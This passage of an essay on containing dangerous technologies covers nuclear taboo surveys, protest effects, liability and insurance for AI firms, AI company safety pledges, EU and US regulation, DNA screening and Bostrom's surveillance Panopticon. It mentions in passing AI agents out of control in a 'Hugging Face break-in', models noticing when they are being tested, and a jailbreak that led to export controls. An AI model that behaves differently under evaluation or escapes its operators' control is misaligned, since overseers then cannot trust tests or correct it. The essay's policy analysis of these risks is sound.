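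Bostrom makes a separate calculation for harm that ordinary people do for gain. He supposes that an action saves anyone who takes it a fraction X of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks an X of less than 1 per cent would probably be enough to tempt half the population. If a great moral improvement raised the threshold from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, it would prevent disaster only where the private gain lay between those figures, which is $400 to $800 for someone earning $40,000 a year.

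Bostrom bases the 1 per cent partly on how little most people give to global charity. He concedes that people might sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to help strangers. Persson and Savulescu's account of psychology partly supports this concession. People mind causing harm more than failing to help, but they mind causing it less when billions of others are doing the same thing.

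Changing people's values could still help indirectly. Bostrom says in a note that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become cooperative enough to support stronger government. Persson and Savulescu similarly want voters who will accept tough laws. Between states, the direct effect of changed values could even be enough, because the ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming if the two rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

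### The nuclear taboo

A norm can change what people do without making them better people. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because they came to see first use as morally unacceptable. She thinks deterrence alone cannot explain this, because the United States also did not use them against opponents that had none, such as North Vietnam. If she is right, a norm has helped restrain the world's most powerful states without a higher authority to enforce it.

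Survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers, have cast doubt on how strong the norm is, at least among the American public. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and few signs of a taboo. Respondents were far more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were more effective than conventional weapons at destroying a critical target. Those who opposed using them seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might later follow against the United States or its allies.

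If that is the main reason, the restraint is fragile. An argument from precedent loses much of its force once another state has set the precedent, whereas most people still think murder is wrong after someone commits one.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then tested a harder case, closer to the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

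About 60 per cent of survey respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, according to Sagan's account in The Harvard Crimson (2017). Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) gives the same figure for a strike that would kill 2 million, so a death toll twenty times higher made almost no difference to approval. An even larger share approved of a conventional bombing raid meant to kill 100,000 civilians, so the taboo on killing civilians looks as weak as the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

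Ordinary polls suggested that Americans were changing their minds about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In August 1945, 85 per cent approved of it, but in 2015 only 46 per cent called it the right thing to do. Sagan and Valentino object that respondents to those polls never had to choose between sparing enemy civilians and sparing American soldiers. They call their own test conservative because a questionnaire cannot recreate the urgency of a real war. But it might also have overstated support, since respondents face no consequences for approving an imaginary strike.

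Their results are also a problem for moral enhancement. Support for the strike was strongly related to a belief in retribution, and most supporters held the Iranian people partly responsible for not overthrowing their government. Women were at least as willing as men to use the bomb, and Sagan attributes this to women being more protective of loved ones. A drug that strengthened altruism and the sense of justice might also strengthen these feelings. Persson and Savulescu would presumably answer that they want altruism to extend to strangers, but a drug would have to do far more to achieve that.

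Other surveys seem to show that the taboo is strong. The Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) surveyed 1,500 Americans, half of them serving soldiers or veterans. UMass Amherst, the lab's university, reported that 83 per cent said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area. The two findings are compatible if people sincerely hold a rule in general but drop it when keeping it would mean American deaths. The second case matters more for containment, because a taboo is needed only when people are tempted to break it.

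More recent work suggests that opinion is less settled than either number implies. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 study by Sagan and Valentino in which Americans' attitudes shifted depending on the arguments they saw in press reports. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws on a series of experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations of the Iran story. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war and that much depends on the context and the individual.

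Tannenwald's claim is mainly about leaders, though, and the public does not vote on nuclear strikes. Researchers have since found significant gaps between elite and public attitudes. The experiments are therefore good evidence that voters would not stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence about whether a president would want to.

### Norms among researchers

Scientists can also refuse to do or publish certain work. Before the Manhattan Project, Szilard persuaded some physicists to withhold results on fission, but others wanted to publish or regarded openness as sacred. More recently, some scientists tried to restrict research on avian flu, and the controversy probably drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Bostrom thinks the ethos of science discourages such restraint, since researchers gain status by being first to discover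 something and share it. He acknowledges that nobody would hear about a suppression that worked.

Bostrom disputes researchers' common claim that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the work. He argues that unless a researcher's effort is wasted, it brings the discovery forward at least a little, and that even a month's delay could matter if the technology is dangerous until a defense exists.

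The recent history of solar geoengineering shows what such a norm can and cannot prevent. One proposed method is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) describes an informal moratorium among universities on outdoor experiments, which formed after protests and has no legal force. In 2022, however, an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released particles from balloons in Mexico, and an independent British researcher ran secret tests with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Both efforts were tiny. The start-up released under 10 grams of sulfur per flight, while a commercial airliner emits about 100 grams a minute. Institutions with reputations to protect followed the norm, and only they were able to run a large experiment. The norm would have failed to contain a technology that could do great damage for $1,000.

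### What protest movements have changed

Protest can work even when the people in charge don't accept the protesters' values. To estimate its influence in each case, Harrison took the probability of the outcome with protests and subtracted the probability without them. If a ban had a 70 per cent chance with protests and 50 per cent without, the effect is 20 percentage points. His definition of protest includes public advocacy as well as demonstrations.

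| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specific cuts in Britain's emissions, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
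| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons program, late 1960s | 1–15 |

These are Harrison's own judgments, made, as he acknowledges, after a few hours' reading on each case. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He looked for cases where protest might have mattered, so the table cannot show how often protest fails. He does distinguish between strong and weak evidence. The Harvard team had planned a dry run in northern Sweden that would release no particles, and its advisory committee put the test on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council published a letter against it. He gives a lower figure for SPICE because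 its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

In Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989. The test site closed two years later. But Harrison argues that protest played only a small part in the country's disarmament, which owed much to American diplomacy and money.

The estimates of protest's effect are lower where several states had to agree. Protest contributed more to Reagan's change of position than to the treaties that followed, and more to national bans on CFCs than to the international rules. This is unsurprising, because protesters can threaten their own government with lost votes but have little influence over other governments. If Harrison is even roughly right about Britain, it also suggests that Persson and Savulescu were too pessimistic about democracy.

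### Pressure on AI companies

Harrison, writing partly in answer to Suleyman, argues that a short pause could be vital even if AI spreads everywhere in the long run. He also thinks electricity and the printing press are poor guides to restraining AI, because individual tinkerers developed them, while a handful of very large companies are building frontier AI. Protesters know where those companies are, but a company that has invested billions is likely to be much less sensitive to criticism than the universities that ran both of the geoengineering experiments protesters helped to stop. Harrison suggests that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated the research.

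He also found that visible disasters helped several movements, and noted in 2023 that AI had produced nothing comparable to Hiroshima. It still hasn't, although the Hugging Face break-in gave campaigners a concrete example of AI agents that were out of control.

Some of the pressure now comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, two months before Amodei's call for slower development, employees released a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Employees have leverage that protesters lack, because a company can ignore a demonstration more easily than it can replace its leading researchers. Bostrom's point about timing applies to them too, since a researcher who stops work delays the result at least slightly. But a rival may hire that researcher. And if a company slows down because of its staff, it has made a pledge that does not bind its competitors, which may keep going.

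In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks forecasters have neglected this kind of resistance. He criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government to AI without serious opposition. He expects people to organize for and against AI before or during its deployment, and thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from their reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that leave out politics, but not yet a reason to expect restraint, because when one side organizes the other responds, and he does not estimate which would win.

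The nuclear surveys are a reason to read polls on slowing AI cautiously. Someone may sincerely favor a slowdown but change their mind on hearing that China would take the lead, or that a cancer treatment would arrive five years later. If a poll leaves out such drawbacks, it measures support that opponents of a slowdown will immediately try to weaken by pointing them out.

Public pressure can only restrain people who have something to lose by ignoring it. Elected governments and large companies do, so pressure might be enough while only a few companies can build frontier models, but it won't restrain someone running a downloaded model at home. To affect everyone, a movement has to win a law that also applies to people who never agreed with it. National bans on CFCs, for example, stopped even people who cared nothing about the ozone layer from buying the banned spray cans. A similar law on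 AI would be harder to enforce, because people misusing private copies of a model are harder to find than CFC producers were.

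## Changing ownership, profit and liability

A movement can press a company to behave better without changing how it makes money. Other reformers want to change that too, by making dangerous activities expensive for the company or by giving control of it to people other than investors.

Economists have two standard reasons for expecting a market to produce too much danger even when nobody in it intends harm. The first is that some of the harm falls on outsiders, which is called an externality. A company that sells an AI system and the customer who buys it each weigh their own gains and losses, but neither has to pay if someone uses the system to attack a third person. The second is that safety is partly a public good, which means that people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. If one laboratory learns how to detect a deceptive model and publishes the method, its competitors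 can use it for free, so each laboratory has some reason to leave the work to others. Nielsen says that the market as currently constructed undersupplies safety, and he doesn't want to rely on altruism to make up the shortfall.

Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. Nobody knows the right share, so this figure alone doesn't prove that 6 per cent is too little. But Anthropic also told investors that safety work has unclear returns and has to compete for funds with computing power and expensive staff.

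### A firm that cannot pay

Liability law is the usual remedy for harm to outsiders. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Strict liability has an advantage for new technologies because courts need not decide what reasonable care means in a field with no settled practice. Amodei prefers a negligence rule. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, that obeying AI regulations should not protect them, and that liability is not enough by itself.

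Both rules have a weakness that the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986): a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is about to release a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. The most that the owners can lose is the whole firm, so their expected loss is 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If p is the probability of the disaster, H the harm and W the value of the firm, the owners' expected loss is

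p × min(H, W)

A $40 billion precaution that removed the risk would benefit society, but the owners would be spending $40 billion to save $10 billion. On financial grounds, they would reject any such precaution costing between $10 billion and $100 billion. They would also have no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. A redesign that cut the possible harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would be worth $80 billion to everyone else but nothing to the owners, since either disaster would bankrupt the firm.

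Victims might not even collect the $1 trillion, because much of a technology company's value is expected future profit, which could vanish along with the company's reputation. Actual payouts are far smaller than the sums in the example. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of $10 trillion, to resolve concerns over children's safety.

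Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japanese law made nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents, without limit, and required the plant's operator, Tepco, to have financial cover of 120 billion yen for the site. The government later estimated compensation alone at nearly 8 trillion yen. Tepco could not meet its liability by itself, so the government kept it going with public money and took majority control in 2012.

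### Insurance and a tax on danger

Compulsory insurance increases the sum that victims can collect. If the firm in the example had to buy cover for the full $10 trillion, an insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least $100 billion, but would lower the price if the firm became safer. The firm would then pay for the danger before anything had gone wrong, and the insurer would have a strong reason to inspect the firm.

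Nobody can sell such a policy, however. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, together have less than $1 trillion of capital, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Even $500 billion of cover would raise the firm's expected cost only from $10 billion to $15 billion. Insurers also rely on few of their customers having a disaster at the same time, but one flaw in a widely used model could affect all of those customers together.

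An insurer would also need to know the probability of a disaster. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models may notice when someone is testing them, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test.

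Taxes avoid the problem of bankruptcy because the state collects the money in advance. Economists call a tax on harm to outsiders Pigouvian, and Nielsen raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax" of this kind. In the example, liability already costs the firm $10 billion in expectation, so a tax of $90 billion would cover the rest of the expected harm. The tax would have to fall in proportion to the risk, so that a firm that halved its risk would save $45 billion in tax and $5 billion in expected liability.

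| Arrangement | Expected cost to the firm | Expected harm it can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $100 billion |
| Liability alone | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| Liability and $500 billion of insurance | $15 billion | $85 billion |
| Insurance for the full $10 trillion, if anyone sold it | $100 billion | $0 |
| Liability and a correctly set tax | $100 billion | $0 |

Most of the difficulty is in setting the tax correctly. Nielsen compares the idea to a carbon tax, but a government cannot measure a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe the way it can measure carbon emissions. If officials thought the risk was 0.1 per cent, they would set the tax at $9 billion, a tenth of what it should be. They could instead tax something measurable, such as computing power. That would slow the industry down, but a careful firm would pay as much as a reckless one that used the same amount of computing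 power.

Nielsen also points out that AI models can benefit outsiders who never pay for them, so a tax based only on the harms might stop worthwhile projects. He suggests charging companies for harm done with open-source models they release. This seems sensible because the developer is easy to find, unlike the people running private copies.

Damages and insurance are useless if a disaster destroys the courts or kills the people who would sue. A tax can still deter firms, but the correct amount would be more than any firm could pay. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone is an expected loss of $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. The tax would therefore amount to a ban, which a government could pass directly.

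The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should award punitive damages for smaller harms that could easily have been catastrophic. Developers would then pay for extreme risks before a catastrophe could bankrupt them or close the courts. The Hugging Face break-in, which did little economic damage, might be a suitable case. But the method depends on near misses, and there may be none before an engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe.

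### Who controls the firm

A company whose directors cared about outsiders might buy the $40 billion precaution anyway. This is the idea behind the public benefit corporation, a legal form that Delaware created in 2013 and that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Its directors must balance investors' interests against those of people the company affects and against a public mission. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* describes how little enforcement there is. The company must report on its progress every two years, but the law requires no independent audit of whether it serves its mission. Only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the stock, or $2 million worth of it, can sue over the mission, so a person harmed by the company's product cannot sue on those grounds.

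The public benefit corporation form does protect directors who choose restraint. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. When Elon Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, Gadinis says, its directors had a duty to sell even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors besides the price. OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security issues, where its board must consider only the mission and not shareholders' interests.

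Anthropic adds further protections. Its seven founders jointly control a single share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the voting power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, but thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The arrangement therefore protects the mission from outside investors, but it gives outsiders very little protection if the founders change their minds.

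Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can still run out of cash, and a long pause would bring that closer. The Los Angeles Times puts Anthropic's commitments for chips and data centers at roughly $500 billion, which the company must pay whether or not it uses them, and thezvi puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

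A board's legal control over a company can be weak in practice if the staff are willing to leave. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

Public ownership would go further. A government does not need to make a profit, and it has to deal with harm to its own citizens, so it has reason to count losses that a private firm would ignore. It could also end a race between domestic companies by merging them. But it has much less reason to count harm to foreigners, and it may be racing other states. The US government's Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, spread fallout over inhabited islands in the Pacific. A state that owns a dangerous technology also has to regulate itself, and it can keep its accidents secret more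 easily than a company can.

### Redirecting innovation

Taxes and liability charge for the harm a technology does. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want society to influence which technologies people develop in the first place. They don't think higher productivity automatically makes everyone better off. In the first decades of Britain's industrial revolution, wages barely rose while working hours got longer. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers shared in the gains only after they had won more political power and new technologies had created new jobs for them.

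Acemoglu and Johnson think today's technology companies put too much effort into replacing workers and monitoring people, and too little into tools that make workers more useful. Their remedies include subsidizing such tools, taxing digital advertising, breaking up the largest companies, and changing a tax system that favors machines over employees. They also want stronger unions and civic groups, since companies will otherwise develop technology in whatever direction suits them. They are encouraged by renewable energy, where subsidies, regulation and public pressure helped turn solar power from an expensive niche technology into a cheap source of electricity.

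This is close to differential technological development, but it relies on subsidies and organized workers instead of altruistic researchers. It would help with containment if it moved investment from general AI systems to specialized ones, which Suleyman thinks are easier to contain. But Acemoglu and Johnson are mostly concerned with wages, inequality and political power, and a technology that is good for workers can still be dangerous. For example, a model that helps laboratory technicians do more advanced work may also help a poisoner. Solar panels were also an easier case because they replace coal, whereas a safer AI product does not stop anyone from building a more dangerous one.

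### What AI companies have promised and done

A company can withdraw its own safety pledge when competition gets harder, which is when people most need the pledge. Anthropic is a good test of whether a company can restrain itself, because its founders left OpenAI partly to pursue their own view of AI safety. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed this promise in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued. Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts, but Fortune says the company's own rules now constrain it significantly less.

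In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The second is hard for companies to take alone, and he notes that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

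Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei partly agrees. According to thezvi, he writes in his second essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

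On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore keep its promise by choosing its own auditor and agreeing with that auditor on the tests.

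The companies have kept some of these promises. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began working inside Anthropic in October. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal communications or, in general, the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

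Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. The first evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture a lot of business.

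OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

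About a month earlier, OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on staff who feel free to talk to them.

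Most of the accord's deadlines are still ahead. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also meet by then.

Anthropic has gone beyond the accord in one respect, by postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company kept selling new models. It released two in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a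 Bulgarian news report.

The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety when no law requires it. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days on everyone, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait his company is testing is less than a quarter as long, which gives some idea of how far a company will go voluntarily.

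### Restraint when rivals are few

Kaplan's claim that stopping alone helps nobody is too strong if there are only a few companies at the frontier. Suppose the leading company is ahead of the next one by a time L and delays its next model by a time D. If the others carry on as before, the first such model arrives later by

min(D, L)

If the leading company is two months ahead, its six-week delay postpones the frontier by six weeks. If there were ten companies, each a week behind the next, the same delay by the leader would postpone it by only one week. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier, so the first case may be closer to the truth. A company that isn't in the lead doesn't postpone the frontier by waiting, but one fewer developer is taking the risk.

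Companies can also copy each other's safety practices more easily when there are few rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The spread of embedded evaluators partly supports him, since OpenAI immediately promised to match the commitment, but what it has delivered so far is weaker. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

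The number of rivals may not stay small. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told La Nación that competition from open-source Chinese models might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their safeguards. Even with a single rival, a leader can slow down only until it has used up its lead. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, concludes that competition makes it very hard for anyone to stop alone, so governments would have to stop the companies and then agree to stop as well.

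## Strengthening the state through licensing, surveillance and preventive policing

Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from racing, but a government can do this only if it has the legal power and knows what the companies are doing. Proposed powers range from inspecting a few firms to watching everyone on Earth. Narrow powers take away less freedom but leave gaps, which give people reasons to argue for wider powers.

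| Power | Whom the state watches | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and licenses | Developers | EU rules for general-purpose AI | Developers the state does not know about |
| Control of chokepoints | Sellers and buyers of a scarce input | DNA synthesis as a monitored service | People who can do without the input |
| Control over users | Customers of a product | The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 | Private copies, and approved users with bad aims |
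| Universal monitoring | Everyone | Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon | Plotters the system misses, and the people who run it |

### Audits and licenses

An audit checks what a developer has done, while a license requires the developer to get permission first. The European Union's AI Act falls between the two. A company can release a general-purpose model without a license. For the most advanced models, however, it must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing one, and it must assess and reduce the systemic risks.

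The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, and that the rules apply wherever a company has its headquarters.

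The largest fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, which is tiny compared with the harm a catastrophe could do. The Commission's other powers matter more. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power can shut off a model, but only one that runs on the provider's own servers.

The Commission also needs people who can tell when to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

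California requires less. Under a law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, the largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As passed, the law did not require an independent audit. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required one every year.

### Chokepoints

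A state can watch fewer people if it controls something that every developer or attacker needs. Under Bostrom's plan for DNA synthesis as a service, the few companies allowed to provide it could check each sequence and customer. He also suggests licenses for amateur biologists and stricter identity checks by firms that supply laboratories.

Many DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported testing 38 suppliers with split and disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six of the suppliers sent the fragments.

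The number of suppliers matters because a buyer needs only one to make a mistake. Suppose each supplier independently stops a dangerous order 95 per cent of the time. A buyer who tries 38 suppliers has an 86 per cent chance of getting the DNA from at least one of them. With three suppliers, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Even perfect screening by suppliers would not stop someone with a benchtop synthesizer, so the plan also requires keeping those machines out of private hands.

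For AI, the chokepoint is computing power. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A single chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about 290,000 days to reach that threshold, so a developer might use 10,000 chips for 29 days. That many chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

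This advantage may not last. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, after three years the developer could train the same model on about 370 chips in the same 29 days. Regulators could lower the threshold to match, but they would have to inspect many more companies, most of them harmless. Controlling large clusters is therefore a good way to slow progress at the frontier, but it is unlikely to keep an existing capability scarce forever.

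### Deciding who may use a product

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for public use. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

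The government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

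The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after letting selected American organizations use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future model releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

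The government showed that it could get a commercial model withdrawn almost immediately. But the order may not have targeted the right people, since an American could have used the same jailbreak and nearly all the foreigners who lost access had presumably done nothing wrong. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a process would be slower, which is a disadvantage if the danger is real and urgent.

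### The High-tech Panopticon

None of these powers would stop the attacker in the "easy nukes" case, who needs only glass, metal and a battery. For a type 1 vulnerability like this one, Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may question the wearer or send an inspector, a drone or the police. Bostrom chose these Orwellian names deliberately. People can take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and machines check that the officers do not abuse their position. Encrypting messages does not hide them from the tag, which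 can film whatever the wearer types or reads.

He says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year. World GDP in 2025 was roughly $117 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share would be about 0.96 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was a little over $200 trillion, and the share would be about 0.55 per cent.

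When Bostrom published the paper in 2019, the share was about 1.2 per cent at market rates and 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity, so his claim was correct only on the second measure. Neither measure is quite right here, because cameras and chips sell at world prices while monitoring staff earn local wages.

The $140 is an assumption, and it is realistic only if the Panopticon's software is accurate enough to raise few alarms. Suppose an officer takes five minutes to check an alarm and works 1,800 hours a year for $20,000. With one alarm per person per month, the world would need about 4.4 million officers, at a cost of $11 per person. With one alarm per person per day, it would need 135 million officers, and their pay alone would come to about $340 per person.

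### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, in line with Bostrom's estimate, and that a system catches 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent people. It catches 7,992 plotters and misses 8. It also flags about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter caught. In general, if b is the share of plotters in the population, s the share of them that the system catches, and f the share of innocent people it flags, the number of innocents flagged for each plotter caught is

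f(1 − b) / (s × b)

When b is one in a million, even a very small f produces a large number. These figures also cover only one round of screening. If the software made a fresh judgment every day with the same error rate, it would produce 8 million false alarms a day, or nearly 3 billion a year.

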